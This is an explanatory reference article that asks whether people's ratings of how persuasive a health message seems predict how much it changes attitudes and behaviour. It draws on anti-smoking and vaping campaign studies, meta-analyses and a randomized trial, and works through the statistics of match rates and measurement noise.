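# Do ratings of how persuasive a message seems predict how much it changes minds?

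## What do persuasiveness ratings and attitude-change tests measure?

Persuasiveness ratings are people's judgments of how convincing or effective a message is. Health agencies, advertisers and, more recently, researchers who study persuasion by AI systems collect them, usually to estimate how far a message will shift what its audience thinks or does, which is harder to find out. Communication researchers call the rating perceived message effectiveness (PME). It most often comes from members of a campaign's target audience. Actual message effectiveness (AME) is the change that a message causes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour, compared with seeing a different message or none. When the outcome is an attitude, researchers call this attitude change, meaning the difference the message makes to how far people agree with a position on a scale.

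In *Perceived impact of mass media campaign messages on smoking and mental health*, Fincham-Campbell, Brose and colleagues (2026) worked with people who had lived with mental illness to develop rough versions of two British stop-smoking films. Both films countered the common belief that cigarettes relieve stress with the message that quitting tends to improve mental health. In the informational film, a voice-over explained the link while drawings of lungs, a brain and a body gradually cleared. In the testimonial, a man who had quit described feeling less stressed and anxious and having more money for things he enjoyed. A health agency that could afford to broadcast only one would have to choose between them.

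An agency choosing between an informational film and a testimonial can ask smokers what they think of each. Fincham-Campbell and colleagues did roughly this, showing both films and a third from an existing regional campaign to 1,504 UK adults who smoked, used to smoke or vaped. After each film, viewers rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether it was worth remembering, attention-grabbing, powerful, informative, meaningful and convincing. The average of the six ratings was the film's perceived message effectiveness (PME) score, which was 3.70 for the informational film and 3.57 for the testimonial. Campaigners run trials like this, called message pretests, before launch to choose among candidate messages. Based on these scores, the agency would broadcast the informational film.

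The other way is for the agency to recruit smokers, show each of them one film picked at random, and then ask them all how harmful they think smoking is, whether they plan to quit and, some months later, whether they tried. If the testimonial group makes more quit attempts, the agency broadcasts the testimonial, whatever viewers thought of it as a film. Fincham-Campbell and colleagues ran a single survey and did not follow anyone's smoking afterwards. They cited earlier work in which the six-item score predicted later quit attempts, and concluded that messages of this kind had "potential to reduce smoking prevalence". That conclusion is about AME, but their own evidence for it was PME.

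### What a rating records

What a rating measures depends on how the question is worded. The six items above are mostly message perceptions, or judgments of the message itself. Effects perceptions are judgments of what the message does to the person rating it, such as Baig's (2021) example, "This ad makes me want to quit smoking". Fincham-Campbell and colleagues also asked about effects, though they kept those questions out of the main score. Their viewers gave the informational film 4.10 for being informative, 3.60 for being convincing and 3.28 for making them more motivated to stop smoking. Nearly four in ten did not smoke at the time, which may explain part of the lower motivation score, but the ratings still show that people can think well of a film and report that it motivated them only modestly.

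Tobacco researchers often use a short effects scale from the University of North Carolina (UNC). Smokers read a message and rate how far they agree that it puts them off wanting to smoke, that it makes smoking seem unpleasant, and that it leaves them worried about what smoking does to their health. In *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) asked Australian drinkers about both the message itself, such as whether it "is easy to understand" and "is believable", and its effect on them, such as whether it "makes me stop and think about my drinking".

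Some questions ask people to predict how a message would affect others. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about physical activity, participants answered "Was the material convincing?" and then judged whether it would help them to win over friends and family. Some studies use no scale. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 147 young people to pick the most and least effective of ten messages. All of these measures count as PME, but finding a film believable, feeling discouraged from smoking and expecting the film to work on a brother are rather different judgments.

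Zhao, Toronjo and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*, draw on the psychologist William McGuire's model, which divides persuasion into two stages. In reception, a person encounters the message, pays attention, becomes interested and understands it. In yielding, the person changes an attitude, remembers it, decides and acts. Ratings typically cover reception, and Zhao and colleagues argue that they are useful because good reception lays the foundation for yielding. That is reasonable, since a film that nobody follows won't persuade anybody, but a smoker can understand and admire an anti-smoking film and keep smoking.

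A PME question is about the message, so only people who have seen the message can answer it, whereas anyone can answer an AME question such as *Do you plan to quit this year?* In *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes*, which had 2,249 participants, the four groups that saw a message have a score for perceived effectiveness and the control group has none. Ratings therefore don't show what people would have thought without the message, which we have to know to measure AME.

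### How an experiment measures an effect

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If smokers chose which film to watch, those already planning to quit might favour the testimonial, which would then look as if it had persuaded them. When smokers are assigned at random and the groups are large, heavy smokers and half-decided quitters are spread about equally between them. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the films or from luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. A survey experiment does this within a questionnaire by randomly choosing who sees a message and then comparing people's answers. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, an experiment with public-health messages, randomly assigned each participant to one of eleven experimental groups or a control group, and nobody saw more than one message.

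A randomized study does not necessarily test AME. In *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, Tripp, Strickland and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 512 daily smokers to five groups. Four groups read anti-smoking messages and the fifth read about television use. The outcome was the UNC scale, so the study shows which messages smokers judged more discouraging, but not whether any participants smoked less.

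Studies score attitudes on different scales, such as out of 5 or out of 100, so researchers usually compare results using a standardised effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The British films differed by 0.13 points and the standard deviation was about 0.8, so *d* is about 0.16. In the study by Tripp and colleagues, the anti-smoking messages scored 1.88 to 2.48 standard deviations higher than the television message. These differences are very large, which is unsurprising because a text about television gives a smoker hardly any reason to agree that it discourages smoking.

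A correlation coefficient, *r*, describes how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (the two rise in perfect step). Noar (2023) tested a version of the UNC scale for young people on ads from the American campaign The Real Cost, and found correlations of −0.14 to −0.37 between the ratings and the young people's attitudes and susceptibility to smoking and vaping. Those who rated the ads higher tended to be less favourable towards tobacco, but the relation was loose. A correlation alone does not show which of the two produced the other.

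The same *r* can also express the difference between two groups. Researchers code everyone who saw the testimonial as 1 and everyone who saw the informational film as 0, then correlate these codes with people's later attitudes. When the groups are of equal size and the effect is small, *r* is about half of *d*.

### Why the experiment is expensive

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, used *r* in this way to summarise experiments comparing versions of a message. They gathered 30 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies), each on one design choice, such as whether to use humour or whether to stress gains or losses. Together these covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 average effects was an *r* of about 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2. These effects measure the difference between versions,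 so a small effect does not mean that the messages themselves are weak. Two films can both work very well and still differ little, and an agency with two films has to detect that difference.

One of the 30 choices, whether to tell a story, is close to the agency's own. Across 34 studies, messages that told a story were slightly more persuasive than messages that did not, with an average *r* of 0.067. At that average, a randomly chosen viewer of the version with a story would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen viewer of the other about 54 times in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a test would need roughly 870 smokers per film, or more than 1,700 for a choice between two.

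The agency cannot simply look up which film will work better. The average result very slightly favours the testimonial, the film that the British viewers rated lower. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. For stories it ran from −0.107 to 0.237, so the next story could easily do worse than the plain version. The interval included effects in both directions for 28 of the 30 design choices, which means a campaign has to test its own two films to find out which works better.

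Testing for attitude change also takes time. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* cites an estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that a campaign with enough reach can be expected to shift attitudes after 12 to 18 months on air and behaviour after 18 to 24. A small trial run would be quicker, but the National Communication Association, a US scholarly body, describes even a mini-version as "time consuming, expensive, and highly impractical". Participants also drop out. Jongenelis and colleagues began with 3,001 drinkers and had 1,749 three weeks later, and those who left were younger on average than those who stayed.

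### Why campaigns ask for ratings

Rating a set of messages can take far fewer people than testing them by experiment. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* (Jankowski, Ennis and colleagues, 2026), respondents rated 24 messages about the risks of smoking and vaping and 12 that encouraged people to quit or switch. Each respondent received US$3.50 for rating five of the risk messages and three of the others. After exclusions, 286 respondents gave each risk message about 60 ratings. An experiment that showed each person one of the same 24 messages would have needed more than 9,000 people to detect a *d* of 0.2 between any two.

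Most of that saving comes from having each person judge many messages. A generous rater scores every film generously, so her generosity cancels out when the films are compared. This is how Fincham-Campbell and colleagues could distinguish ratings of 3.70 and 3.57 with some confidence (the 95 per cent interval for the gap ran from 0.09 to 0.18). Attitude change is harder to test this way, because once the first film has changed a smoker's view of cigarettes, the second film starts from the new view, and a single question at the end can't show how much each film contributed. Rating questionnaires can also be very short, since Noar found that one rating item performed about as well as three.

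*On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness*, a review of how researchers use these measures, explains that campaigners want to tell effective messages from ineffective ones before spending scarce money on distributing them, and that ratings serve as a proxy for the messages' effects. A proxy is useful if it ranks the messages in the right order, even when it is wrong about how large the effects are.

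### Comparing people and comparing messages

Suppose the agency had ratings of many films and, from an experiment, a record of who later tried to quit. It could test whether viewers who gave higher ratings were also more likely to try to quit, which is an individual-level correlation. It could also test whether films with higher average ratings had larger average effects, which is a message-level correlation. With only two films, the message-level comparison can show only whether the higher-rated film also had the larger effect. Researchers have described both kinds of comparison in published work as a link between perceived and actual effectiveness.

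A few experiments have collected both measures for the same messages. *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* compares a targeted message about e-cigarettes with two nontargeted ones in each of three groups of smokers. In one group, the targeted message received lower ratings and produced weaker intentions to quit. In another, smokers rated the targeted message as more persuasive, but their intentions to quit were about the same whichever message they saw. With fewer than 70 smokers per message, the experiment was far too small to detect a difference of the usual size, so the second result may be a real disagreement between the measures or only a failure to detect an effect. An agency choosing between two films on a limited budget needs to know how often such disagreements are real, and so when it can rely on ratings, the cheaper measure.

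## Do people who rate a message as convincing change more afterwards?

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pointed out in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* that researchers had for years chosen campaign messages by their ratings without checking whether ratings were related to persuasion. To check, they pooled 40 correlations between people's ratings of a message and the same people's attitudes, from about 3,000 respondents. The average correlation was 0.41, and 95 per cent were positive.

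If ratings and attitudes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means that when two such respondents are picked at random, the one who gave the higher rating also has the more favourable attitude about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Dillard, Weber and Vail corrected their figure for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise in either measure. Questionnaire answers are noisy, so a viewer who ticks 4 on Monday might have ticked 3 on Tuesday. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, for instance, a corrected 0.41 would come from an observed 0.33. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how closely opinions of a message and attitudes are related. But a campaign has only the noisy ratings, so 0.41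 is too high for its purposes.

Dillard, Weber and Vail also found signs that the correlation varies with features of the study, but which features mattered depended on the type of analysis. The 0.41 is therefore an average over studies whose true correlations probably differ, and it gives little help in predicting the correlation in the next study.

The outcome was an attitude rather than a behaviour, and the correlation doesn't show how much that attitude changed. A smoker who already thinks smoking is foolish might watch the testimonial film, rate it convincing, and keep the same opinion. Her high rating and anti-smoking attitude would both raise the correlation, even though the film hadn't changed her mind.

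### Ratings and later quitting

What people do weeks or months later is harder to predict from ratings. Noar, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Does perceived message effectiveness predict the actual effectiveness of tobacco education messages?*, searched for tobacco studies that had followed the same people over time, and found six. In every one, ratings predicted at least one outcome. That alone is weak evidence, since a study with five unrelated outcomes would find at least one significant link by chance about 23 per cent of the time. But ratings predicted most of the outcomes the six studies examined, including whether people remembered the ads, whether they talked about them and what they believed about smoking.

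Noar, Barker and colleagues could pool results for two outcomes. Ratings correlated at 0.256 with intentions to quit and at 0.201 with quitting behaviour. The researchers called these correlations small to medium, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in people's outcomes a straight-line prediction from their ratings would account for. That share is about 4 per cent for quitting behaviour, between 6 and 7 per cent for intentions, and about 17 per cent for attitude, using the corrected correlation. The other 96 per cent of the variation in quitting comes from other factors, such as how dependent smokers are, whether their partners smoke, and luck.

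A correlation that explains only four per cent of the variance can still be useful. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of smokers will try to quit in the next few months, and that the group is split into the half who rated the ads higher and the half who rated them lower. A correlation of 0.20 between being in the higher half and trying to quit would mean that about 39 per cent of the higher raters try, against about 21 per cent of the lower raters. That difference could help a quitline decide whom to telephone first, but the best guess for any one smoker in either half would still be that they won't try.

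The wording of the rating question seems to matter here too. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that followed smokers over time. Davis and colleagues measured message perceptions, meaning smokers' opinions of the ads themselves. They found that smokers who gave higher ratings to ads from the American campaign Tips From Former Smokers had higher odds of trying to quit by the follow-up. Brennan and colleagues measured both message perceptions and smokers' sense that an ad had affected them personally, and only the second predicted changes in their smoking three weeks later.

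In studies that follow people over time, a quit attempt cannot have caused a rating given before it. But an earlier wish to quit could have caused both. Smokers who are already close to quitting may like anti-smoking films more and quit sooner, whether or not the films have any effect.

### Does the rating cause the change?

Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) examined the direction of cause in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* A viewer might move towards a film's position because they judge it effective, or might move first and call it effective afterwards. Dillard and colleagues argued that if the judgment comes first, campaigners can trust ratings and might even persuade people by raising their opinion of a message, but that if the attitude comes first, ratings are useless for planning campaigns.

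A rating can be a result of persuasion and still be a good indicator of it. For example, a film might change a smoker's mind, and she might then rate it as effective because of that change. Ratings mislead when they reflect attitudes that viewers already had before the film.

Dillard, Shen and Vail used structural equation modelling to test whether ratings influence attitudes or the reverse. In this method, the researcher draws a diagram of which variable influences which, works out the correlations it implies, and compares them with the data. Ratings and attitudes alone can't show the direction, because their correlation is the same whichever way the arrow points. Adding another variable can help, because the two directions may then imply different correlations.

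Suppose that viewers' fear correlates at 0.50 with their ratings and at 0.20 with their attitudes, and that ratings correlate at 0.40 with attitudes. If fear raises the rating and the rating moves the attitude, fear should correlate with attitude at 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20, which matches. If instead fear moves the attitude and the attitude raises the rating, fear should correlate with ratings at 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08, which is far below 0.50. Data like these would therefore favour the diagram in which the rating comes before the attitude.

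Dillard, Shen and Vail ran this kind of analysis on two cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once, with 202 and 204 participants. Both surveys were about messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. Two more studies, with 140 and 237 participants, used 13 public service announcements in total. In all four studies, the diagram running from rating to attitude fit the data better. A fifth study, an experiment with 119 people and two announcements, had a similar result.

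Five results in the same direction are some evidence, but a good fit only shows that one causal model matched the data better than the others the researchers tried. When participants answer every question in one sitting, the researchers have to assume the order of events. If the model leaves out how much viewers already wanted to quit, it can't rule out that this wish produced both their rating of the message and their answer about quitting. Dillard, Shen and Vail limited their conclusion to the conditions in which campaigners test messages.

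Surveys repeated over time give less clear evidence. *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs* (Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues, 2022) used five waves of data on 1,128 people from the evaluation of a national youth tobacco campaign. Higher ratings predicted stronger agreement in a later wave with the beliefs the campaign wanted to encourage, and stronger agreement also predicted higher ratings later. The researchers interpret this as influence in both directions. That is plausible, since a teenager who comes to believe that smoking is harmful will probably find the next ad more convincing. But the study was observational, so a family's disapproval of smoking could explain some of the association in each direction.

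Another way around the problem is to use each message's average rating instead of people's own ratings. In the research behind the National Communication Association's *Efficient Campaign Evaluation*, more than 1,000 smokers across the United States each watched four anti-smoking ads chosen at random from a pool of 100. The researchers averaged each ad's ratings across everyone who saw it. Smokers who happened to see better-rated ads came away with stronger intentions to cut down, to talk to a friend or relative about quitting, and to quit.

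Each ad had about 40 raters, so one smoker's enthusiasm could hardly change its average rating, and because the ads were randomly selected, smokers eager to quit couldn't choose the better ones. This is much stronger evidence against reverse causation than a path diagram. However, the outcomes were intentions measured immediately after viewing, and each smoker had seen four ads by then, so the effect of any single ad can't be isolated.

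### A trial that followed ratings and outcomes

Ma and colleagues also ran their own trial, with the advantage that they randomly assigned whether people saw campaign ads. In 2021 they recruited 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who vaped or had not firmly ruled it out. One group watched three ads from The Real Cost about the health harms of vaping, such as lung damage, and another watched three of the campaign's ads about addiction. The control group watched three videos in which a narrator read neutral facts, such as how manufacturers make vaping devices, over black text on a white screen. Each participant watched the same three videos at each of three weekly visits and answered a final survey a week later.

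After the videos, the adolescents answered three effects questions, including one on how much the ad discouraged them from vaping. They also answered the six message questions that Fincham-Campbell and colleagues later asked viewers of the British films. They then answered questions about their susceptibility to vaping, such as whether they would use a vape if a best friend offered one.

The ads modestly reduced susceptibility to vaping. At the last survey, it averaged 2.18 on a four-point scale among adolescents who had seen campaign ads and 2.36 in the control group, a *d* of 0.17. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* (Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2022), the main report of the trial, adds that the ads strengthened beliefs about addiction and harm. They also made adolescents less susceptible to smoking cigarettes, which none of the rating questions had asked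 about.

Ratings from the first visit correctly predicted the direction of the effect but were a poor guide to its size. The campaign ads scored higher than the control videos on both scales, but the gap in effects perceptions was a *d* of 0.89, about five times the gap in susceptibility three weeks later. On the message questions, adolescents gave the control videos of narrated text an average of 4.03 out of 5, close to the 4.28 for the professionally made ads, even though the control videos were not designed to be attention-grabbing, powerful or worth remembering.

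Ma and colleagues also compared the two sets of campaign ads. The health ads were rated higher than the addiction ads (*d* = 0.21 on the effects scale and 0.14 on the message scale). Susceptibility at the end was also slightly lower in the health group (2.16 against 2.21), but that difference could easily be due to chance. A simple two-group comparison would need more than 6,000 adolescents per group to detect a *d* of 0.05 reliably. The trial shows that ratings can distinguish real ads from neutral ones, but few campaigns need help with that. It doesn't show whether ratings can identify the better of two serious candidates.

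#### Which adolescents were less open to vaping

Ma and colleagues also found that adolescents who gave higher ratings at the first visit were less susceptible to vaping over the four surveys. After adjusting for trial group, earlier exposure to the ads and demographics, adolescents who rated the ads one standard deviation higher on effects perceptions had susceptibility scores about 0.38 standard deviations lower. The difference for message perceptions was 0.17. Beyond those background factors, effects perceptions explained a further 14 per cent of the variance between adolescents, and message perceptions a further 2 per cent.

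The adolescents were randomly assigned to videos but chose their own ratings, so random assignment doesn't rule out that these figures reflect earlier differences between them. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, race, ethnicity and parents' education, but not for how open each person had been to vaping before the first ad. A girl who was already fairly sure she would never vape could truthfully report that the ad discouraged her and that she would turn down a friend's offer, even if it hadn't changed her mind. Ma and colleagues also accept that asking the same people two similar questions may have created some of the association.

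#### How much of the effect ran through the ratings

The researchers also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the ads' effect passed through the ratings. This splits the total effect into an indirect part, in which the ads raise ratings and higher ratings go with lower susceptibility, and a direct part, which is the remainder. The total effect was −0.28 in standardised units. The indirect effect through effects perceptions was −0.30, leaving a direct effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The indirect effect through message perceptions was only −0.04, which they calculated as 17 per cent of the total.

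Effects perceptions appear to account for the whole effect, but the indirect effect is the product of two links, and random assignment supports only the first, that the ads raised ratings. The second is the association between ratings and susceptibility across individuals, which is open to all the doubts just described. If existing opinions about vaping exaggerate that association, they also exaggerate the indirect effect, and an analysis can show full mediation when ratings accounted for much less. Measuring ratings at the first visit and susceptibility at later ones puts them in the right order, but it doesn't remove the influence of opinions that adolescents already held when the study began. Ma and colleagues left it unclear whether a high rating is a step toward change or just a sign that an ad has the qualities that produce change.

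### Where the evidence stands

Researchers were still relying on these findings in 2025 and 2026. Jankowski and colleagues justified their use of ratings by citing the earlier meta-analyses on quit intentions and cessation. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) partly justifies asking people how persuasive they found online ads by citing Ma and colleagues' trial. It presents the trial as evidence against critics who say that a correlation across people cannot show which message is better. The trial is weak evidence against this criticism because Ma and colleagues treated each group's three ads as a block, acknowledged that they could not assess individual messages, and found no detectable difference in outcomes between the two blocks of campaign ads.

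Research shows that people who rate a message as more convincing tend to hold attitudes closer to it and, to a lesser degree, are more likely to act on it later. The correlation was 0.41 with attitudes, 0.26 with intentions to quit smoking and 0.20 with quitting. Some of the drop from the first figure to the others may come from the correction for attenuation, or from comparing many topics with tobacco alone. But the last two figures come from the same small set of longitudinal studies, and there too the ratings were linked less strongly to quitting than to intending to quit.

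## Do the higher-rated messages change more minds?

An agency choosing between two anti-smoking films needs to know whether the one viewers rate higher also changes more minds. Correlations across people can't answer this, because they compare viewers, not films. In *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness* (2018), O'Keefe reviewed 35 studies that had both ratings and measured effects for at least two messages, which gave him 151 pairs to compare. The message with the higher rating also had the larger effect in 58 per cent of the pairs, which O'Keefe reported was not significantly different from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

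A reviewer counts a pair of messages as a match if the one with the higher average rating also had the larger average effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The size of the lead doesn't matter. In the vaping trial by Ma and colleagues, for example, the health ads were slightly ahead of the addiction ads on both measures, so the pair would be a match, even though the gap in susceptibility could easily be due to chance. A pair in which the better-rated ad persuaded twice as many people would count the same. Combining different outcomes is probably a smaller problem, since *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reports that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

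A study with two messages has one pair, a study with three has three, and a study with ten has 45. If all 35 studies had tested only two messages, there would be 35 pairs, so most of the 151 pairs must have come from studies that tested more than two.

### Why the average rank correlation is below zero

For each study, O'Keefe also ranked the messages by rating and by effect, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation across the 35 studies was −0.053, which is effectively zero. It seems odd that this average is slightly negative when the higher-rated message was more effective more often than not.

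The explanation is that the two figures weight the studies differently. The average correlation gives each study equal weight, whereas the percentage gives each pair of messages equal weight, so a study with seven messages (21 pairs) counts 21 times as much in the percentage as a study with two (one pair). Many of the studies had only two messages, and their rank correlation can only be +1 or −1, because the two rankings put the messages in either the same order or opposite orders.

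An invented set of 35 studies shows how much the overall match rate and the average rank correlation can differ. Suppose 28 studies tested two messages each, four tested six and three tested seven, which makes 151 pairs. Suppose also that the higher-rated message changed more minds in 12 of the 28 small studies and in 76 of the 123 pairs from the large ones. The overall match rate is then 88 out of 151, or 58 per cent. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of matching pairs minus the share of mismatching pairs. It averages −0.14 in the small studies and, if the large studies all had the same match rate, is 0.24 in each of those. The average over all 35 studies is about −0.07, close to O'Keefe's figure.

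So the match rate was probably lower in the studies with few messages than in those with many. That might be because ratings work better across a wide range of messages, or because a few large studies happened to have high match rates. The average of −0.053 is also imprecise. When most of the values being averaged are +1 or −1, the standard error for 35 studies can be as large as 0.17, which would put the 95 per cent interval at roughly −0.39 to 0.28. The true average could be moderately negative or moderately positive, so this is weak evidence that ratings are useless to campaigners.

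### How strong a link 58 per cent implies

A match rate is hard to judge by itself, but a standard result in probability converts it into a correlation. This calculation and those below that build on it were done for this reference.

Call the two messages in a pair A and B. Subtract B's average rating from A's, and B's effect from A's. Which message gets the label A is arbitrary, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of both differences, so over many pairs each difference averages zero. If the two differences also follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ, then

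P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The two differences share a sign exactly when the higher-rated message also has the larger effect, so P is the match rate.

The formula can be derived by plotting each pair as a point, with its difference in rating on one axis and its difference in effect on the other, then stretching and tilting the plot until the cloud of points is equally dense in every direction. One straight line through the centre then separates the pairs in which A has the higher rating from those in which B does, and another does the same for the larger effect. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ), which is a right angle when ratings and effects are unrelated and shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1. Ratings and effects disagree only in the two opposite wedges with this angle, which together take up a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Subtracting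 that share from 1 gives the formula.

A match probability of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.25 between messages' ratings and their effects. A correlation of 0.5 would have produced matches in 67 per cent of pairs, and one of 0.9 in 86 per cent. Across people, ratings correlate with attitudes at 0.41. The same correlation between ratings and effects across messages would have produced matches in about 63 per cent of pairs.

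The estimate of 0.25 from O'Keefe's sample is imprecise. If the 151 pairs were independent of one another, the usual 95 per cent interval for a share of 58 per cent would run from about 50 to 66 per cent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0 to 0.48. Because the interval starts almost exactly at chance, 58 per cent is borderline significant, and a slightly different test could put it on either side of the conventional threshold.

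The 151 pairs are not independent, however. If an experiment with six messages overestimates the effect of one, that error affects all five pairs containing that message, so the sample contains less information than 151 independent pairs would. If it were worth only 75 independent pairs, the interval would widen to between 47 and 69 per cent, and ρ could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.57. If each study were worth only one pair, the interval would run from 42 to 74 per cent, with ρ from −0.26 to 0.69. The true interval is probably wider than the naive one but narrower than these.

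The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same in every setting, but 58 per cent could be an average across very different settings. If ρ were 0.5 for half the pairs and 0 for the other half, the match rates would be 67 and 50 per cent, which average to about 58.

### Noise in the measured effects

The 58 per cent figure may be low because the measured effects are unreliable. A small experiment could put the informational film slightly ahead of the testimonial even if the testimonial changes more minds, and O'Keefe's scoring would then count a rating that correctly favoured the testimonial as wrong.

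Noise of this kind weakens a correlation, the same effect that Dillard, Weber and Vail corrected for in their pooling. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between messages, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If reliability is 0.3, the square root is about 0.55, so a true correlation of 0.45 would look like 0.25. The higher-rated message would then be the truly better one in about 65 per cent of pairs, but it would have the larger measured effect in only 58 per cent.

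The analysis here should correct only for noise in the effects. An agency has to choose its film using noisy ratings, but it wants to know what the film will do when thousands of smokers see it, not what a small experiment measured.

Whether a reliability of 0.3 is realistic depends on how many people saw each message and how much messages really differ. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's pooling of 30 design choices, two versions of a message typically differed by a *d* of about 0.2. The table shows what would happen if the true correlation between ratings and effects were 0.45, the true differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.2, and a separate group of people saw each message.

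| People per message | Reliability of the measured effects | Match rate for ratings | Match rate for a perfect pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 58% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 60% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 62% | 80% |
| 400 | 0.89 | 64% | 89% |
| No noise at all | 1.00 | 65% | 100% |

Noise could therefore explain the gap between 65 and 58 per cent if the studies had about 20 people per message, or about 85 if the true differences between messages are only half as large. Samples of both sizes are common in communication research, so this explanation is plausible. When effects are measured on 20 people per message, even a pretest that always identified the truly better message would score only 68 per cent, so 58 is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

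But allowing for noise doesn't make the 58 per cent figure evidence that ratings work. Correcting for a reliability of 0.3 multiplies both ends of the naive interval for ρ by the same factor, so the upper end rises from 0.48 to about 0.87 while the lower end stays at roughly zero. The correction makes O'Keefe's data less informative, leaving little evidence either that ratings work or that they fail.

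Outside health communication, *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compared ways of predicting which of two ads more people would remember a day later. Copy testing, in which advertisers try ads out on consumers, was right for 59 per cent of the pairs, almost the same as O'Keefe's figure for ratings. A checklist of how well each ad followed published principles of persuasion was right for 75 per cent, which it could hardly have achieved if the outcome had been too noisy to predict. However, remembering an ad is a poor measure of attitude change, and the ads were all for practical products that people think hard about before buying.

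### The replies to the review

Three replies followed in the same journal in 2018. In one, Noar, Barker and Yzer objected to the review's mixture of studies, in which researchers had measured perceived effectiveness in many different ways and sometimes taken the ratings and the effects from separate samples of people.

The variety of measures is a fair concern, since there is no reason why message perceptions and effects perceptions should predict effects equally well. Jongenelis and colleagues, who compared the 58 per cent with the 0.41 while developing their alcohol scale, suspected that differences between measures explained part of the conflict. But 58 per cent is an average, so if some measures do better, others do worse. If campaigners don't know which measures are better, 58 per cent is the fairest guess for the one they use. The objection is a reason to compare the measures, but it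 doesn't help an agency that has already collected ratings.

The objection to separate samples is weaker, because pretests also use separate samples. A few hundred people rate the films, and then a different and much larger audience sees the campaign. A measure that predicts effects only among the people who gave the ratings is of little use to an agency. Separate samples can still mislead if they come from different populations. If students rate the films and researchers measure the outcomes in long-term smokers, a mismatch between ratings and outcomes may only show that the two groups respond differently. A campaign could avoid this problem by recruiting raters from its own audience.

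Using one sample for both measures has its own drawback, because it can produce matches by luck. Suppose two films are equally good, 50 smokers see each, and the testimonial group happens to include more people who already want to quit. Those people will probably like their film more and report stronger intentions to quit afterwards, so the testimonial will lead on both measures. If ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.3 among people who see the same film, the chance gaps between the group averages will also correlate at 0.3. That is somewhat below the corrected average of 0.41 in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. At 0.3, the sign formula gives a match rate of 60 per cent for films that differ in neither appeal nor effect.

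That is slightly higher than O'Keefe's 58 per cent. Real films differ in appeal, which reduces the problem, and larger groups reduce it further. But some of the matches in his count may still come from it, and if so, his review overstates how well ratings predict persuasion. Separate samples remove the problem entirely, so they are a cleaner test of Noar, Barker and Yzer's question.

#### Reliable, valid and efficient

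The title of Cappella's reply states its argument: *Perceived message effectiveness meets the requirements of a reliable, valid, and efficient measure of persuasiveness*. Reliability is the easiest of these claims to accept. When Jongenelis and colleagues asked the same drinkers about the same message three weeks apart, the agreement between their answers was 0.83 for effects perceptions and 0.66 for message perceptions, where 1 would be perfect. But this shows only that a person's rating is fairly stable, and a stable rating could reflect how a drinker feels about drinking less rather than whether the message works.

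The case for validity is stronger than O'Keefe allows. Cappella and other researchers showed each smoker four anti-smoking ads drawn at random from a pool of 100. O'Keefe excludes this study because it can't isolate the effect of any single ad. It does have that limitation, but it is still evidence about messages. Smokers who happened to see better-rated sets had stronger intentions to quit, so better-rated ads must have done more on average. However, this is only one study on one topic, and it can't rank individual ads or show how often the better-rated of two would be more effective.

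Ratings are cheap, but how much that matters depends on what the same money would buy in an attitude experiment. An agency needs hundreds of people per film to detect a typical difference between two films with confidence. But if it has to broadcast one of them anyway, it only needs to choose the better film more often than it would otherwise, and a much smaller experiment is enough for that.

The last column of the table shows how often a perfect pretest would agree with a noisy experiment, which is also how often that experiment would be right. If the true differences between messages have a standard deviation of 0.2, an experiment with 50 people per film would favour the better film 75 per cent of the time. If the true differences are half that size, the figure is 65 per cent. So an agency choosing between two films could run an experiment with a total of 100 participants and expect to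 do at least as well as it would with the ratings, even on the generous assumption that noise explains why the ratings performed poorly.

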